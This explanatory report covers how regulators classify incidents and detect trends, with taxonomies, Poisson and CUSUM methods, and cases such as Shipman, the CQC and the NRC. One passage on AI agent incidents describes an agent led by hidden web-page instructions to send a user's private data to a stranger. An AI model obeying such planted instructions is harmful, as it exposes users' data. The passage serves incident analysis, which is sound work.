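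Other studies of HFACS differ on its reliability. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), air traffic controllers and human factors specialists coded the findings in 14 incident reports, and agreement was low in both groups. But Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, found the system reliable when 125 safety professionals used it after a two-day workshop.

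The task may explain much of the difference. Ergai and colleagues gave their participants 95 causes already extracted from accident reports, so the participants only had to classify them. *Letter to the Editor* (2017), a defence of HFACS by researchers who had run their own reliability study, attributes poor results elsewhere partly to a lack of training and partly to asking coders to identify the causes before classifying them. That explanation is fair, but it is little help to a regulator, whose staff have to do both.

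Coders tend to agree more on broader categories. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers coded the same patient complaints and measured their agreement with Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that corrects for uneven classes. Agreement was 0.69 on the general area of the problem and 0.55 on its specific category. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, kappa was 0.95 for the main type of incident and 0.82 for the categories one level below.

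A good agreement score can also cover only part of the coding. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* reported a kappa of 0.73, but this was based on the first category given to each report, because kappa assumes that each item has only one. The figure does not measure agreement on any further categories.

### AI incident taxonomies

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI systems. It hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main taxonomies and divides them into those that classify incidents by cause and those that classify them by harm. It also discusses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI incident, which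 lists four kinds of harm.

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for dangerous medical advice but skips the test for one model because of a deadline. After the release, a chatbot running on that model tells a user to take too much of a medicine, which makes the user ill. The table shows roughly how coders might classify this event.

| Scheme | What coders record | Code for this event |
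|---|---|---|
| Harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Whether the harm is tangible, whether it has occurred, and its type | Tangible harm to physical health that has occurred |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical failure | Chatbot, transformer neural network, possible gap in training data |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused it, whether on purpose, and when | AI system, unintentional, after release |
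| MIT domain taxonomy | One of seven risk domains and 24 subdomains | The domain that covers harmful advice |
| OECD definition | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, or property, communities and the environment | Injury to a person's health |

None of these codes would reveal the skipped test, because none of the schemes classifies incidents by the commitment that a developer broke. The OECD definition comes closest, since its category for rights includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, but a voluntary promise to test a model is not a legal obligation. If the same developer skipped its tests ten times, coders could file the results under ten different harms and failures, and nobody searching the database by category would see the connection.

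Another limitation is that nobody has applied any of the hosted taxonomies to the whole AI Incident Database, according to Sidhu and colleagues. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. By October 2024 the database held 815 incidents. CSET had two people classify each incident independently, followed by peer review and spot checks, which helps with consistency but makes the work slow. Until someone classifies the rest, a count by category may reflect which incidents were classified more than which failures are common.

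What counts as one incident is unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeated occurrences of the same failure should count as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database has a separate label, "variant", for an event that shares its causes, harms and type of system with an earlier incident. This keeps the list of incidents tidy, but an analyst who leaves out variants will miss the repetition that suggests a systemic lapse. Categories can also go out of date quickly as technology changes. A list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other", but revising the list makes it harder to compare new incidents with old ones.

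Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to record several causes of one event involving an AI agent, which carries out tasks by using tools such as web browsers. Their framework separates factors in the system, factors in its surroundings, and errors in how the agent understood or carried out the task. For example, an agent might send a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions and the developer had not built in adequate checks on what the agent reads. The developer can fix the checks, and whoever runs the agent can block the page.

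The framework would help investigators avoid settling on a single root cause, but its four groups of system factors are technical: training data, training methods, standing instructions and the software around the model. An investigator would still have to ask, for example, why the developer's staff approved a release without a promised test. The framework also depends on records such as the agent's activity logs and written reasoning, which public databases usually lack.

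### Grouping reports by machine

Human editors at the AI Incident Database decide whether each new report describes an incident already on file. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, tested whether software could help, using 3,805 reports about 815 incidents. A language model converted the title and description of each report and incident into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts about similar things. The software then compared each report with every incident and ranked the incidents by similarity.

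The researchers trained the model on 75% of the reports and tested it on 475 others. The correct incident was among the top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports and among the top ten for 99.0%, compared with 58.4% and 66.6% for a standard word-matching method. With only titles and no descriptions, the best model put the correct incident in the top three just 77.2% of the time.

The results were weaker when the researchers added the training reports in chronological order, in five batches, to imitate a growing database. The share of reports for which the software ranked the correct incident in the top three started at 92.1%, fell to 88.3% after the third batch and ended at 95.3%, which still leaves out about one report in 21. Russo and colleagues conclude that performance consistently improves with more data, but the top-three share fell partway through, and the top-ten share was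 the same at the end as at the start (97.5%).

The test was also easier than an editor's real job because every report in it belonged to an incident in the database. The results therefore do not show whether the software can recognise an incident that nobody has reported before. If editors relied on it too heavily, they might attach a new failure to an old incident that merely sounds similar.

Such software can reduce double counting by grouping reports of the same event, but similar wording is a poor guide to whether separate events share a cause. A report of a chatbot giving bad medical advice and a report of a coding agent deleting files would share few words, even if the same skipped test led to both incidents. Russo and colleagues accept that their method may miss causes that a report does not describe, and they suggest using large language models to look for deeper causal links in future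 work.

If a regulator used a language model to assign codes, it would need to test the model the same way as a human coder. A single accuracy figure could be misleading. In the earlier example, a model that labelled all 100 events "equipment" would agree with either human coder 80% of the time, as often as the two humans agreed with each other, but its kappa would be zero and it would miss every staffing problem.

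## How to tell a real trend from chance

Once events have consistent labels, an analyst can count them, but the counts vary even when nothing at the organisation has changed. A jump from two events to five may therefore reflect a real change or only chance. Statistical tests estimate how often chance alone would produce such a jump. They do not identify what caused the events, but they help a regulator decide where to send inspectors.

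### Rates

A count of events can rise while the rate, which allows for exposure, falls. Suppose one branch of the restaurant chain records 12 warm refrigerators in a year when it serves 40,000 meals, and 18 the next year, when it serves 90,000. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 3 to 2 per 10,000 meals.

Changing the denominator can reverse the apparent trend. If the branch had four refrigerators in both years, the rate per refrigerator rose from 3 to 4.5 a year. This is the better measure here, because a refrigerator can break down however many meals the branch serves. Complaints about the food would be better counted per meal. Medical researchers often account for time as well as the number of people. For example, *Safety of lecanemab in real-world patients with Alzheimer's disease* counts harms per 100 patient-years, so 50 patients who take the drug for two years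 count as much as 100 who take it for one.

Some exposure is also riskier than the rest. A doctor whose patients are mostly over 80 will have more patients die than a doctor who treats university students, however good the care. Medical statisticians therefore use patients' ages and illnesses to estimate how many deaths to expect, then compare the actual number with the estimate. They call this risk adjustment.

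### The Poisson test

Suppose an invented site has averaged two events a year for a long time and then has six. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k events is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With an average of 2 events a year, the formula gives a 13.5% chance of no events, 27.1% of one, 27.1% of two, 18.0% of three, 9.0% of four and 3.6% of five. That leaves 1.7% for six or more, so chance alone would produce such a year about once in 60 years.

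The 1.7% is the probability of such a high count if nothing has changed at the site, not the probability that nothing has changed. The probability of a real change also depends on how often sites get worse and on what else the regulator knows about this one.

The test's assumptions often fail. If one bad delivery leaves a kitchen with three faulty refrigerators, the three faults are not independent. Organisations also tend to differ more than the Poisson distribution predicts. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, call this "overdispersion". It can reflect real differences in quality, but also poor risk adjustment or figures that depend on policy choices. If analysts ignore it, most organisations may look extreme.

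One remedy is to estimate how much organisations normally differ and widen the limits to match. Pulling in the most extreme values first keeps the organisations the method is meant to catch from distorting the estimate. But the method treats the normal spread as acceptable, so it will not reveal a weakness that most organisations share.

### Screening many organisations at once

Suppose a regulator oversees 95 of these invented sites, all still averaging two events a year. Each has a 98.3% chance of staying below six events in a year, but the chance that all 95 do so is only about 20%. There is therefore about an 80% chance that at least one site reaches six, even though no site's average has changed. If the regulator picks out that site and considers only the 1.7% chance of a single site reaching six, it will think it has found a problem when the high count may be due to chance.

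A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real problems. If the regulator waits for nine events, the chance of a false alarm at any site falls to about 2%. But a site whose true average had doubled to four would have a 2% chance of reaching nine in a year, compared with 21% for reaching six. Another option is to treat six events as a reason to check the next year's data. An unchanged site that has reached six once has only a 1.7% chance of doing so again the next year, but a dangerous site would go another year without a remedy.

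A very large number of tests will inevitably produce some false alarms, so statisticians try to limit the false discovery rate, the share of signals that are false. In an example from Spiegelhalter and colleagues, the American rating system HealthGrades gave hospitals one star or five if their results fell outside the range that should contain 90% of average hospitals. Chance alone would put about 10% of hospitals outside that range, and HealthGrades reported 20–30%. Between a third and a half of the hospitals it flagged were therefore probably no different from average.

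In 2007 England's healthcare regulator began to screen hospital deaths for about 1,200 groups of patients at 160 trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. This could have meant around 200,000 data series, although analysts pooled some of the rarer conditions. Spiegelhalter and colleagues, several of whom worked on the system, aimed to keep false positives below 10% of signals. The system produced 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008. After checking for explanations such as the way a hospital recorded its data, the regulator pursued 42 with the trusts. In 2009–2010 about 30% of alerts led to an improvement plan. Some of the other 70% may also have reflected real rises in recorded deaths, which can have innocent causes.

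The Mid Staffordshire trust had triggered alerts since mid-2007, but it repeatedly blamed coding problems, and the investigation did not begin until March 2008. Investigators later found sustained excess deaths and many organisational failures. The regulator paused its alerts for adult patients in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and had not restarted them by December 2024, according to the *Witness Statement of Lisa Annaly* (2024).

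### Control charts and cumulative sums

The more often a regulator tests the same site, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If it ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every quarter, an unchanged site would have a 64% chance of failing at least once in five years. Factories faced this problem before hospitals did, and their engineers developed charts for continuous monitoring.

The simplest method is the control chart, which plots each count against a fixed limit. Engineers often set the limit three standard deviations ("three sigma") above the average. For Poisson counts, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, so a site that averages one event a quarter has a limit of 1 + 3 × 1 = 4.

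A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. For the same site, the analyst could use this rule:

S = max(0, previous S + count − 1.5)

The 1.5 is halfway between the normal average of one and an average of two, the deterioration the regulator wants to catch in this example. A quarter with two or more events raises the sum, and a quarter with one or none lowers it. The alarm goes off when S passes 4. The table shows eight quarters of invented data.

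| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

No quarter comes close to the control chart's limit of 4 events. But the last five quarters are all slightly bad, and only the cumulative sum takes account of that, so it passes its alarm level in the eighth quarter.

The sum never falls below zero, so a good record cannot offset a later decline. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, explains that this lets the chart detect a deterioration quickly even after a run of good results. Without the floor, the sum would have fallen to −2.5 over the first three quarters and reached only 2 by the end.

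The cumulative sum detects a lasting rise sooner than the control chart but gives more false alarms. If the site's true average doubled from one event a quarter to two, the cumulative sum would take about two years to give an alarm and the control chart nearly five. If the average stayed at one, the cumulative sum would give a false alarm about once in 46 years and the control chart about once in 68. The control chart is better at catching a sudden spike. A single quarter with five events would pass its limit at once but would raise the cumulative sum from zero to only 3.5, so it makes sense to run both. With 95 sites, the regulator should expect about two false alarms a year from the cumulative sums alone.

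Hospitals often use a version that adjusts for each patient's risk. Let p be the expected probability that a patient dies, and R the factor by which the odds of death rise in the change the chart should detect. In the formula from *Debate*, each death adds log[R / (1 − p + Rp)] to the sum and each survival adds log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)], which is negative. If R is 2, the death of a patient with a 5% risk adds 0.64, and that of a patient with a 50% risk adds 0.29. If they survive, the sum falls by 0.05 for the first patient and 0.41 for the second. A surgeon who takes on difficult cases therefore does not trigger an alarm just because more of their patients die.

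England now has a national cumulative-sum system for maternity units. It covers stillbirths and newborn deaths among babies carried to full term. NHS England's *Annex 4* says these outcomes were chosen partly because poor care is often a likely cause. According to NHS England, the data refresh daily, and the system emails its users as soon as the running total passes an amber or red threshold. The unit must then carry out a safety check within eight working days, according to Clinical Services Journal's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns*. Under this escalation rule, staff do not decide whether a signal deserves attention. In *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, Spiegelhalter (2024) argues for fixed rules of this kind because hospital units can deceive themselves about emerging problems.

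The journal describes an amber alert as 95% confidence that an increase is real, which could mislead. If this means that an unchanged unit has a 5% chance of an amber alert over some period, then about five of every 100 unchanged units would get false alerts in that period.

### Harold Shipman and the Bristol heart operations

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, examined whether statistical monitoring could have exposed him sooner. They applied a method closely related to the cumulative sum to deaths among his patients aged 65 and over. Depending on the source of the data and the comparison group, it would have raised an alarm in 1985 or 1997.

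The researchers also tested the method on heart operations on babies at Bristol Royal Infirmary, where their high death rate led to a public inquiry. Using records from 1984 to 1995, they found that the method could have raised an alarm after the publication of a national register of heart surgery in 1991. For comparison, they tested a team of heart surgeons in London, whose results did not differ significantly from those expected.

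An alarm in 1985 would have come 13 years before Shipman's arrest. In a 2024 statement, Spiegelhalter put the number of deaths by 1985 at around 40. That is probably too low, because a woman Shipman killed in January 1986 was the 65th victim on the public inquiry's list (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004, *Shipman's statistical legacy*). Spiegelhalter and Best also stress that detection was possible only in theory, because nobody had ever made data on individual family doctors' death rates available.

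Testing an alarm only on Shipman, a known murderer, cannot show how many innocent doctors would also trigger it, so the Shipman Inquiry commissioned a trial at Imperial College London using data on 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Shipman and 11 others passed the alarm threshold. Many of the 11 others' patients had died in care homes, which probably explained these doctors' high death rates. England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors, so at the same rate about 320 would have triggered an alarm. Even after adjustment for patients' ages, death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors.

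In this more realistic trial, the signal for Shipman came only about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, according to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a public inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital. That much warning could still have saved lives, but it is far less than the 13 years that the 1985 result suggests.

The Bristol deaths were easier to spot than Shipman's murders. *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2025) calls Bristol an outlier because there was a clear gap between its results and those of every other centre. Shipman's death rate was extreme, but some doctors had even higher ones. Someone would have had to look into his patients' deaths to tell him apart from a doctor who cared for many dying people. A witness to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) likewise said that the signal would not have shown that Shipman was a murderer, but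 would have made an investigation necessary.

### Disproportionality

Sometimes an analyst has reports but no exposure data. Drug regulators, for example, often receive reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took the drug and had no trouble. They can still check whether one kind of side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. This method is called disproportionality analysis, and it can be used for other kinds of report too. Suppose a regulator holds 50 reports about several firms, with these invented figures.

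| | Late disclosure | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All other firms | 6 | 34 | 40 |

Late disclosure accounts for 60% of the reports on Firm A (6 of 10) and 15% of those on the other firms (6 of 40). Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 4.

With so few reports, the analyst should also check how far chance could explain the result. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, uses a related measure, the reporting odds ratio. For Firm A, this is (6 × 34) / (4 × 6) = 8.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 39. The study counts a result as a signal only if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1. Firm A meets both conditions, but the interval is wide, so 12 reports of late disclosure can establish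 little.

The ratio gives the regulator a reason to ask Firm A how it handles disclosure, but it does not show that Firm A discloses late more often than its competitors. If Firm A had 1,000 disclosures to make and its competitors had 500 in total, Firm A's rate of reported lateness would be 0.6%, half its competitors' 1.2%, even though its reporting ratio is 4.

The ratio also depends on a firm's other problems. If Firm A fixed everything except its late disclosures, only the six reports about them would remain, and its ratio would rise from 4 to 6.7. A much worse firm, with 60 late disclosures and 340 other failures, would have the same 15% share as the firms in the bottom row and would not stand out. Disproportionality can therefore show what kind of failure is typical of an organisation but is a poor way to rank organisations by how badly they behave.

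Drug researchers give similar warnings. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out that databases of reported side effects leave out people who took a drug and had no problem, so nobody can use them to properly estimate the drug's risk. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* adds that disproportionality analysis cannot show causation and can only suggest hypotheses for better studies. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, disproportionality measures had only weak to moderate correlations with the relative risks from such studies.

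The method has an advantage over a plain count when a firm reports every kind of event twice as readily as its competitors, because the firm will have twice as many reports but the same ratio. The ratio can change if the firm reports some kinds of event more readily than others.

### The English care regulator's risk scores

Regulators can also combine many indicators into a single score and inspect the organisations that look riskiest. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, has a strong reason to try this, because in 2015 it had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 providers. From 2013 to 2015 it used a tool called Intelligent Monitoring to rate each hospital trust on about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and reports from whistle-blowers. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated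 risk. The CQC added up each trust's scores and placed it in one of six bands, based on its total as a percentage of the worst possible total.

Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, compared these scores with the results of 103 inspections, in which large teams of specialists rated the trusts. They used the last score before each inspection.

| | Good or outstanding | Requires improvement or inadequate | Total |
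|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (bands 1–3) | 11 | 39 | 50 |
| Low risk (bands 4–6) | 10 | 43 | 53 |

The tool was right about 49 of the 103 inspections, or 47.6%. Inspectors gave one of the two poor ratings in 78% of the high-risk cases and 81% of the low-risk ones, so the score did not help predict which inspections would end in a poor rating. If the CQC had predicted a poor rating for every inspection, it would have been right 80% of the time.

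The score did slightly better at identifying the 13 trusts that inspectors rated inadequate, the worst rating. Six of them were among the 27 trusts in the highest risk band (22%), and seven were among the other 76 (9%). But a regulator that inspected only the highest band would have missed more than half of the inadequate trusts. The difference could easily be due to chance, especially since it was the strongest result from several ways of grouping the bands. The overall accuracy was 72.8%, lower than the 87% that a regulator would get by predicting "not inadequate" every time.

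With only 13 inadequate ratings, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Griffiths and colleagues also consider explanations other than useless data. The tool gave every indicator the same weight, although some may predict quality better than others. Most of the data covered whole trusts, so it could have hidden one bad department. The inspectors' ratings may have been unreliable, and the CQC may have used other information to decide which trusts to inspect first. Whatever the reason, the CQC could not safely have used the score to decide which hospitals to leave alone.

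An earlier English system had more success. Each trust's board had to declare publicly whether the trust met a list of core standards, and the regulator checked these declarations against data relevant to each standard. It then inspected the 10% of trusts that looked most likely to have hidden a failure, along with a random sample of the others. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that in 2006 inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations they checked at the high-risk trusts and 13% at the randomly chosen ones.

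The two systems used different data and standards, so the comparison is loose. Still, the earlier one was used to check whether a particular claim was true, which may be easier to judge from routine data than whether a whole hospital is good. The regulator also needed the random inspections to tell whether finding problems at 26% of its targets was any better than it would have done by choosing targets at random.

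### When events are very few

Many organisations have too few serious events for any of these methods to work well on annual counts. They can instead measure the time between events. Suppose a site has a serious event every 24 months on average. If events happen at random, the chance that the next one follows within t months is 1 − e^(−t/24). The chance of a second event within two months of the first is 8%, which is not very surprising. But the chance of two more events within three months of the first is only 0.7%.

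This method lets the analyst react as soon as an event happens instead of waiting for the end of the year. It also avoids splitting a cluster that runs from November to February between two annual totals. But it takes a long time to show an improvement. Even if nothing had changed, this site would have an 8% chance of going five years without an event.

The analyst can also pool several kinds of event, for example by counting all missed safety checks together. This gives larger counts, but it helps only if the events are likely to share a cause. Otherwise, a rise in one kind can go unnoticed in the total.

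Analysts can also compare an organisation with its own past. This avoids much of the difficulty of finding similar organisations, since a hospital's patients and equipment usually change slowly, but the analyst still has to allow for changes in the organisation's work. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007), a study of newborn babies' health, used births from 2001 to 2004 as the baseline for 2005 and monitored first-time mothers separately from the rest.

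A baseline from a single year can be badly wrong. The Taunton and Somerset trust had 37 cases of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, in 2002–2003 and 23 the next year. The government based the trust's targets for reducing infections on the lower figure, and the trust missed them in each of the next three years, with 40, 41 and 38 cases. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, the government had penalised trusts that happened to have a good year in 2003–2004. An organisation with a permanently bad record benefits from being compared with its own past, because the comparison will make it look normal.

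Spiegelhalter's 2025 statement applies the method to the Countess of Chester Hospital. Its neonatal unit recorded 1, 3, 3, 2 and 3 deaths a year from 2010 to 2014, then 8 in 2015. If the true rate were exactly the average of the first five years, 2.4, the chance of eight or more deaths in a year would be about 0.3%. But five years of small numbers give only a rough estimate of the true rate, and after allowing for this, Spiegelhalter puts the chance at 0.8%. That is low enough for an "alert", which statisticians usually set at 2.5%, but not for an "alarm" at 0.1%. The UK has about 150 neonatal units, so he would expect about one signal this strong every year by chance.

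Other monitoring systems produced different results for the same hospital. The CQC's system, which looked only for clear outliers, did not flag the hospital's newborn deaths in 2015 or 2016. A prototype of the new maternity system, which covers only babies born at full term, would have produced an alert around August or September 2015. A national audit put the hospital in its red category for 2015, but that category included about 30% of units, and the audit did not publish the figures until 2017.

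## Why the number of reports can mislead

Control charts and cumulative sums treat each report as an event. But an event reaches the database only if somebody notices it and then reports it, so the number of reports depends on three things:

reports = events × share noticed × share of noticed events that staff report

Suppose refrigerators at the restaurant chain get too warm 200 times in a year. Staff check the temperatures only twice a day, so they notice just 40% of these events. They report a quarter of the ones they notice, because the last cook to report one got into trouble. The next year the chain replaces its worst refrigerators, fits alarms to some of the others and promises not to punish anyone for reporting.

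| | Events | Share noticed | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 40% | 25% | 20 |
| Second year | 160 | 50% | 50% | 40 |

The number of reports doubles, although warm refrigerators have become 20% less common. Head office could wrongly conclude that its kitchens had got worse, and a Poisson test would not prevent this mistake. If the chain had always averaged 20 reports a year, the chance of 40 or more in a year would be about 1 in 19,000, so head office could correctly rule out chance as the reason for the increase.

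### How much goes unreported

Staff may report only a small share of incidents. *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on incident reporting, cites the Royal College of Anaesthetists' estimate that self-reporting picks up about 30% of the incidents an independent audit detects. Some groups also report more than others. In one intensive care unit, nurses filed 621 reports over about a decade and medical staff filed 77. Nurses outnumbered other staff on each shift and spent more time with patients, so the gap does not prove that doctors hid anything. But it meant that the unit learned much more about bedside care than about how doctors planned and coordinated treatment.

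Surveys suggest that many health workers never report incidents. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys about harm and other problems involving medical devices. About 45% of health workers had encountered such an event, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different sets of surveys, and the results varied widely, so the gap is only approximate.

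Some people do not know where to report incidents. Saudi Arabia's regulator received two reports about medical devices in 2008, 410 in 2012 and 68 in 2013, according to *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices*. The drop in 2013 probably does not mean that devices became six times safer in a year. In the same study, over 66% of the intensive care nurses surveyed at one hospital had experienced errors with devices, but only 2% could correctly name the national reporting system. In India, reports about devices increased markedly after new rules took effect in 2017 and officials made reporting easier, according to *Implementation of adverse event reporting for medical devices, India*.

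### Poor safety or honest reporting

Many patient-safety researchers treat a rising number of reports as a good sign, because it suggests that staff are willing to report. In *Change in the Number of Patient Safety Reports*, Koike, Ito and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to 96,332 reports that staff at a large Japanese hospital filed between April 2004 and March 2020. The hospital had declared a blame-free policy, trained all its staff every year, given them positive feedback and made its electronic reporting form easier to use.

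Koike and colleagues divided the 16 years into three periods and compared the number of reports per hospital worker. Reports of near misses and events that did no harm rose from each period to the next. Reports of moderate harm rose only between the second period and the third. Reports at the two most severe levels, which include deaths and permanent injuries, did not change significantly. The researchers think staff first got used to reporting events that carried little blame, and later overcame their fear of reporting events that had harmed a patient.

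The order of the changes fits this explanation, but the study had no independent measure of how many patients came to harm. The later rise in moderate harm could mean that treatment had become more dangerous. The stable figures for severe harm are only weak evidence against this, because such events were rare. The researchers also chose their three periods based on increases in the number of reports, which made them likely to find differences between the periods. The hospital encouraged staff from different professions to report the same event, so duplicates may account for some of the increase in reports.

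### What can separate the two explanations

The share of reported events that are severe can help show whether a rise in reports comes from better reporting. Severe events are usually harder to overlook or hide, so better reporting should mainly add near misses and minor events. If the restaurant chain's reports doubled but the number of customers who fell ill stayed the same, better reporting would be the more likely explanation. If illnesses doubled too, head office should suspect that its kitchens had got worse. The check fails if managers conceal severe events, and it reveals little when there are only one or two a year.

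Independent inspections can measure under-reporting directly. Suppose auditors examine a random sample of the chain's refrigerators and find 50 warm spells, of which staff had reported 15. The reporting rate is 30%, so 60 reports from the whole chain would suggest about 200 warm spells. If a second audit a year later found a rate of 60%, head office would expect the number of reports to double even if warm spells were no more frequent. The estimated number of warm spells is likely to be too low if the auditors miss the same inconspicuous ones that staff miss.

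Automatic recorders do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. But they can be expensive, somebody has to interpret the data, and staff may fear that managers will use the recordings to punish them. According to *Conclusions*, such fears had been a powerful barrier to putting recorders on British trains, and fewer than 20% of trains carried them in 1999.

### When the difference comes from the regulator

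Inspectors' findings depend on who does the inspecting, even though they don't depend on the operator's honesty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides the country's nuclear plants among four regional offices. *Nuclear Power* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared the regions' findings from 2000 to 2012. In the table, low-level findings are green findings and severity level IV violations, and serious findings are everything above those levels.

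| | Northeast | Southeast | Midwest | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Inspection hours per reactor | 21,600 | 16,100 | 21,100 | 18,900 |
| Low-level findings per 1,000 inspection hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Serious findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Reactors in the West had 2.7 times as many low-level findings as those in the Southeast. NRC officials suggested that inspection hours might explain the gap, but inspectors in the West also found 2.3 times as many per hour. (GAO put this difference at more than 3.5 times, but it divided by the number of reactors as well as by the hours, which exaggerates the gap.) Officials also pointed to time under extra oversight and the reactors' age, but reactors in both regions had averaged about 11 quarters under extra oversight, and those in the Southeast were older.

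Ownership was a more promising explanation. In the Southeast, 94% of reactors belonged to a group of plants under the same owner or manager, compared with 24% in the West. NRC officials said companies with several plants often fix a fault at all of them after inspectors find it at one. But the Midwest had a higher share of reactors in such groups than the Northeast (71% against 62%) and still had more low-level findings per reactor. Officials also suggested that poor maintenance might contribute, but GAO could not get the data to test this.

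Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the West, believed that the western office looked for low-level findings more aggressively. Some managers interpreted the threshold for recording a finding differently, and regions could combine several problems into one finding or record them separately. The rates of serious findings were more similar, at 1.9 per reactor in the Southeast and 2.2 in the West. NRC officials attributed this to the closer review that serious findings receive.

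These habits also affected the NRC's search for patterns. The NRC generally declared a "substantive cross-cutting issue", which brought extra oversight, if a plant had four findings in a year with the same cross-cutting cause and the NRC was concerned about the plant's progress in dealing with them. Inspectors in the West gave at least one cross-cutting label to 66% of findings, compared with 50% in the Southeast. Between 2001 and 2012, the NRC declared such an issue at 12 of 14 plants in the West and seven of 18 in the Southeast. Some of the western plants may have been worse run, but plants there also had more findings that could count toward a pattern.

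In response to GAO's recommendations, the NRC did its own analysis and, according to GAO, confirmed in December 2014 that its regions applied some of the guidance differently. That does not show how much of the gap between regions came from the inspectors and how much from the plants. Comparisons within one region avoid part of the problem, but a single region's figures can still change when the regulator revises its criteria. The number of nuclear findings later fell after a change in screening.

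Mistakes in data entry can distort the figures further. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021) checked 142 violations in the enforcement track that the NRC keeps separate from its colour-graded findings. NRC staff had entered 50 of them (35%) incorrectly in the database. Some of these errors, such as a missing identification number, would hardly affect a search for patterns. But 13 of the violations did not belong in that track, so a simple count would have been about 10% too high unless other violations were missing.

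A single misfiled entry could push a plant over the threshold for a follow-up inspection. The auditors also learned of a software flaw that could cause one of the database's standard reports to display correct entries incorrectly. They found that inspectors had followed the guidance on screening problems, so the database could be inaccurate even when inspectors were careful.

### Late and hidden reports on medical devices

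In the US, manufacturers that learn that one of their medical devices has malfunctioned, or may have contributed to a death or serious injury, must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a peer-reviewed study of 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022.

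| Time from manufacturer's notification to FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The headline figure was over 1.2 million late reports, but more than half of these had missing or invalid dates. Only about 600,000, or 13.5% of all reports, can be shown to be late. *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2025) quotes the study's more careful wording, that nearly a third of reports were "not demonstrably submitted" in time. The 600,000 still include 1,004 reports of deaths, about 7% of all the deaths in the data.

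Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those about low-risk devices. The researchers could not determine why manufacturers reported late or whether the delays had harmed anyone.

Reporting delays can hide a trend or create a false one. If a manufacturer holds back its reports for six months and then files them all at once, a chart based on the date of receipt will show a quiet half-year followed by a spike. Plotting the events by the date they happened removes the spike, but the most recent months will still show too few events until the late reports arrive. Road safety regulators have had a similar problem with a car maker's late crash reports.

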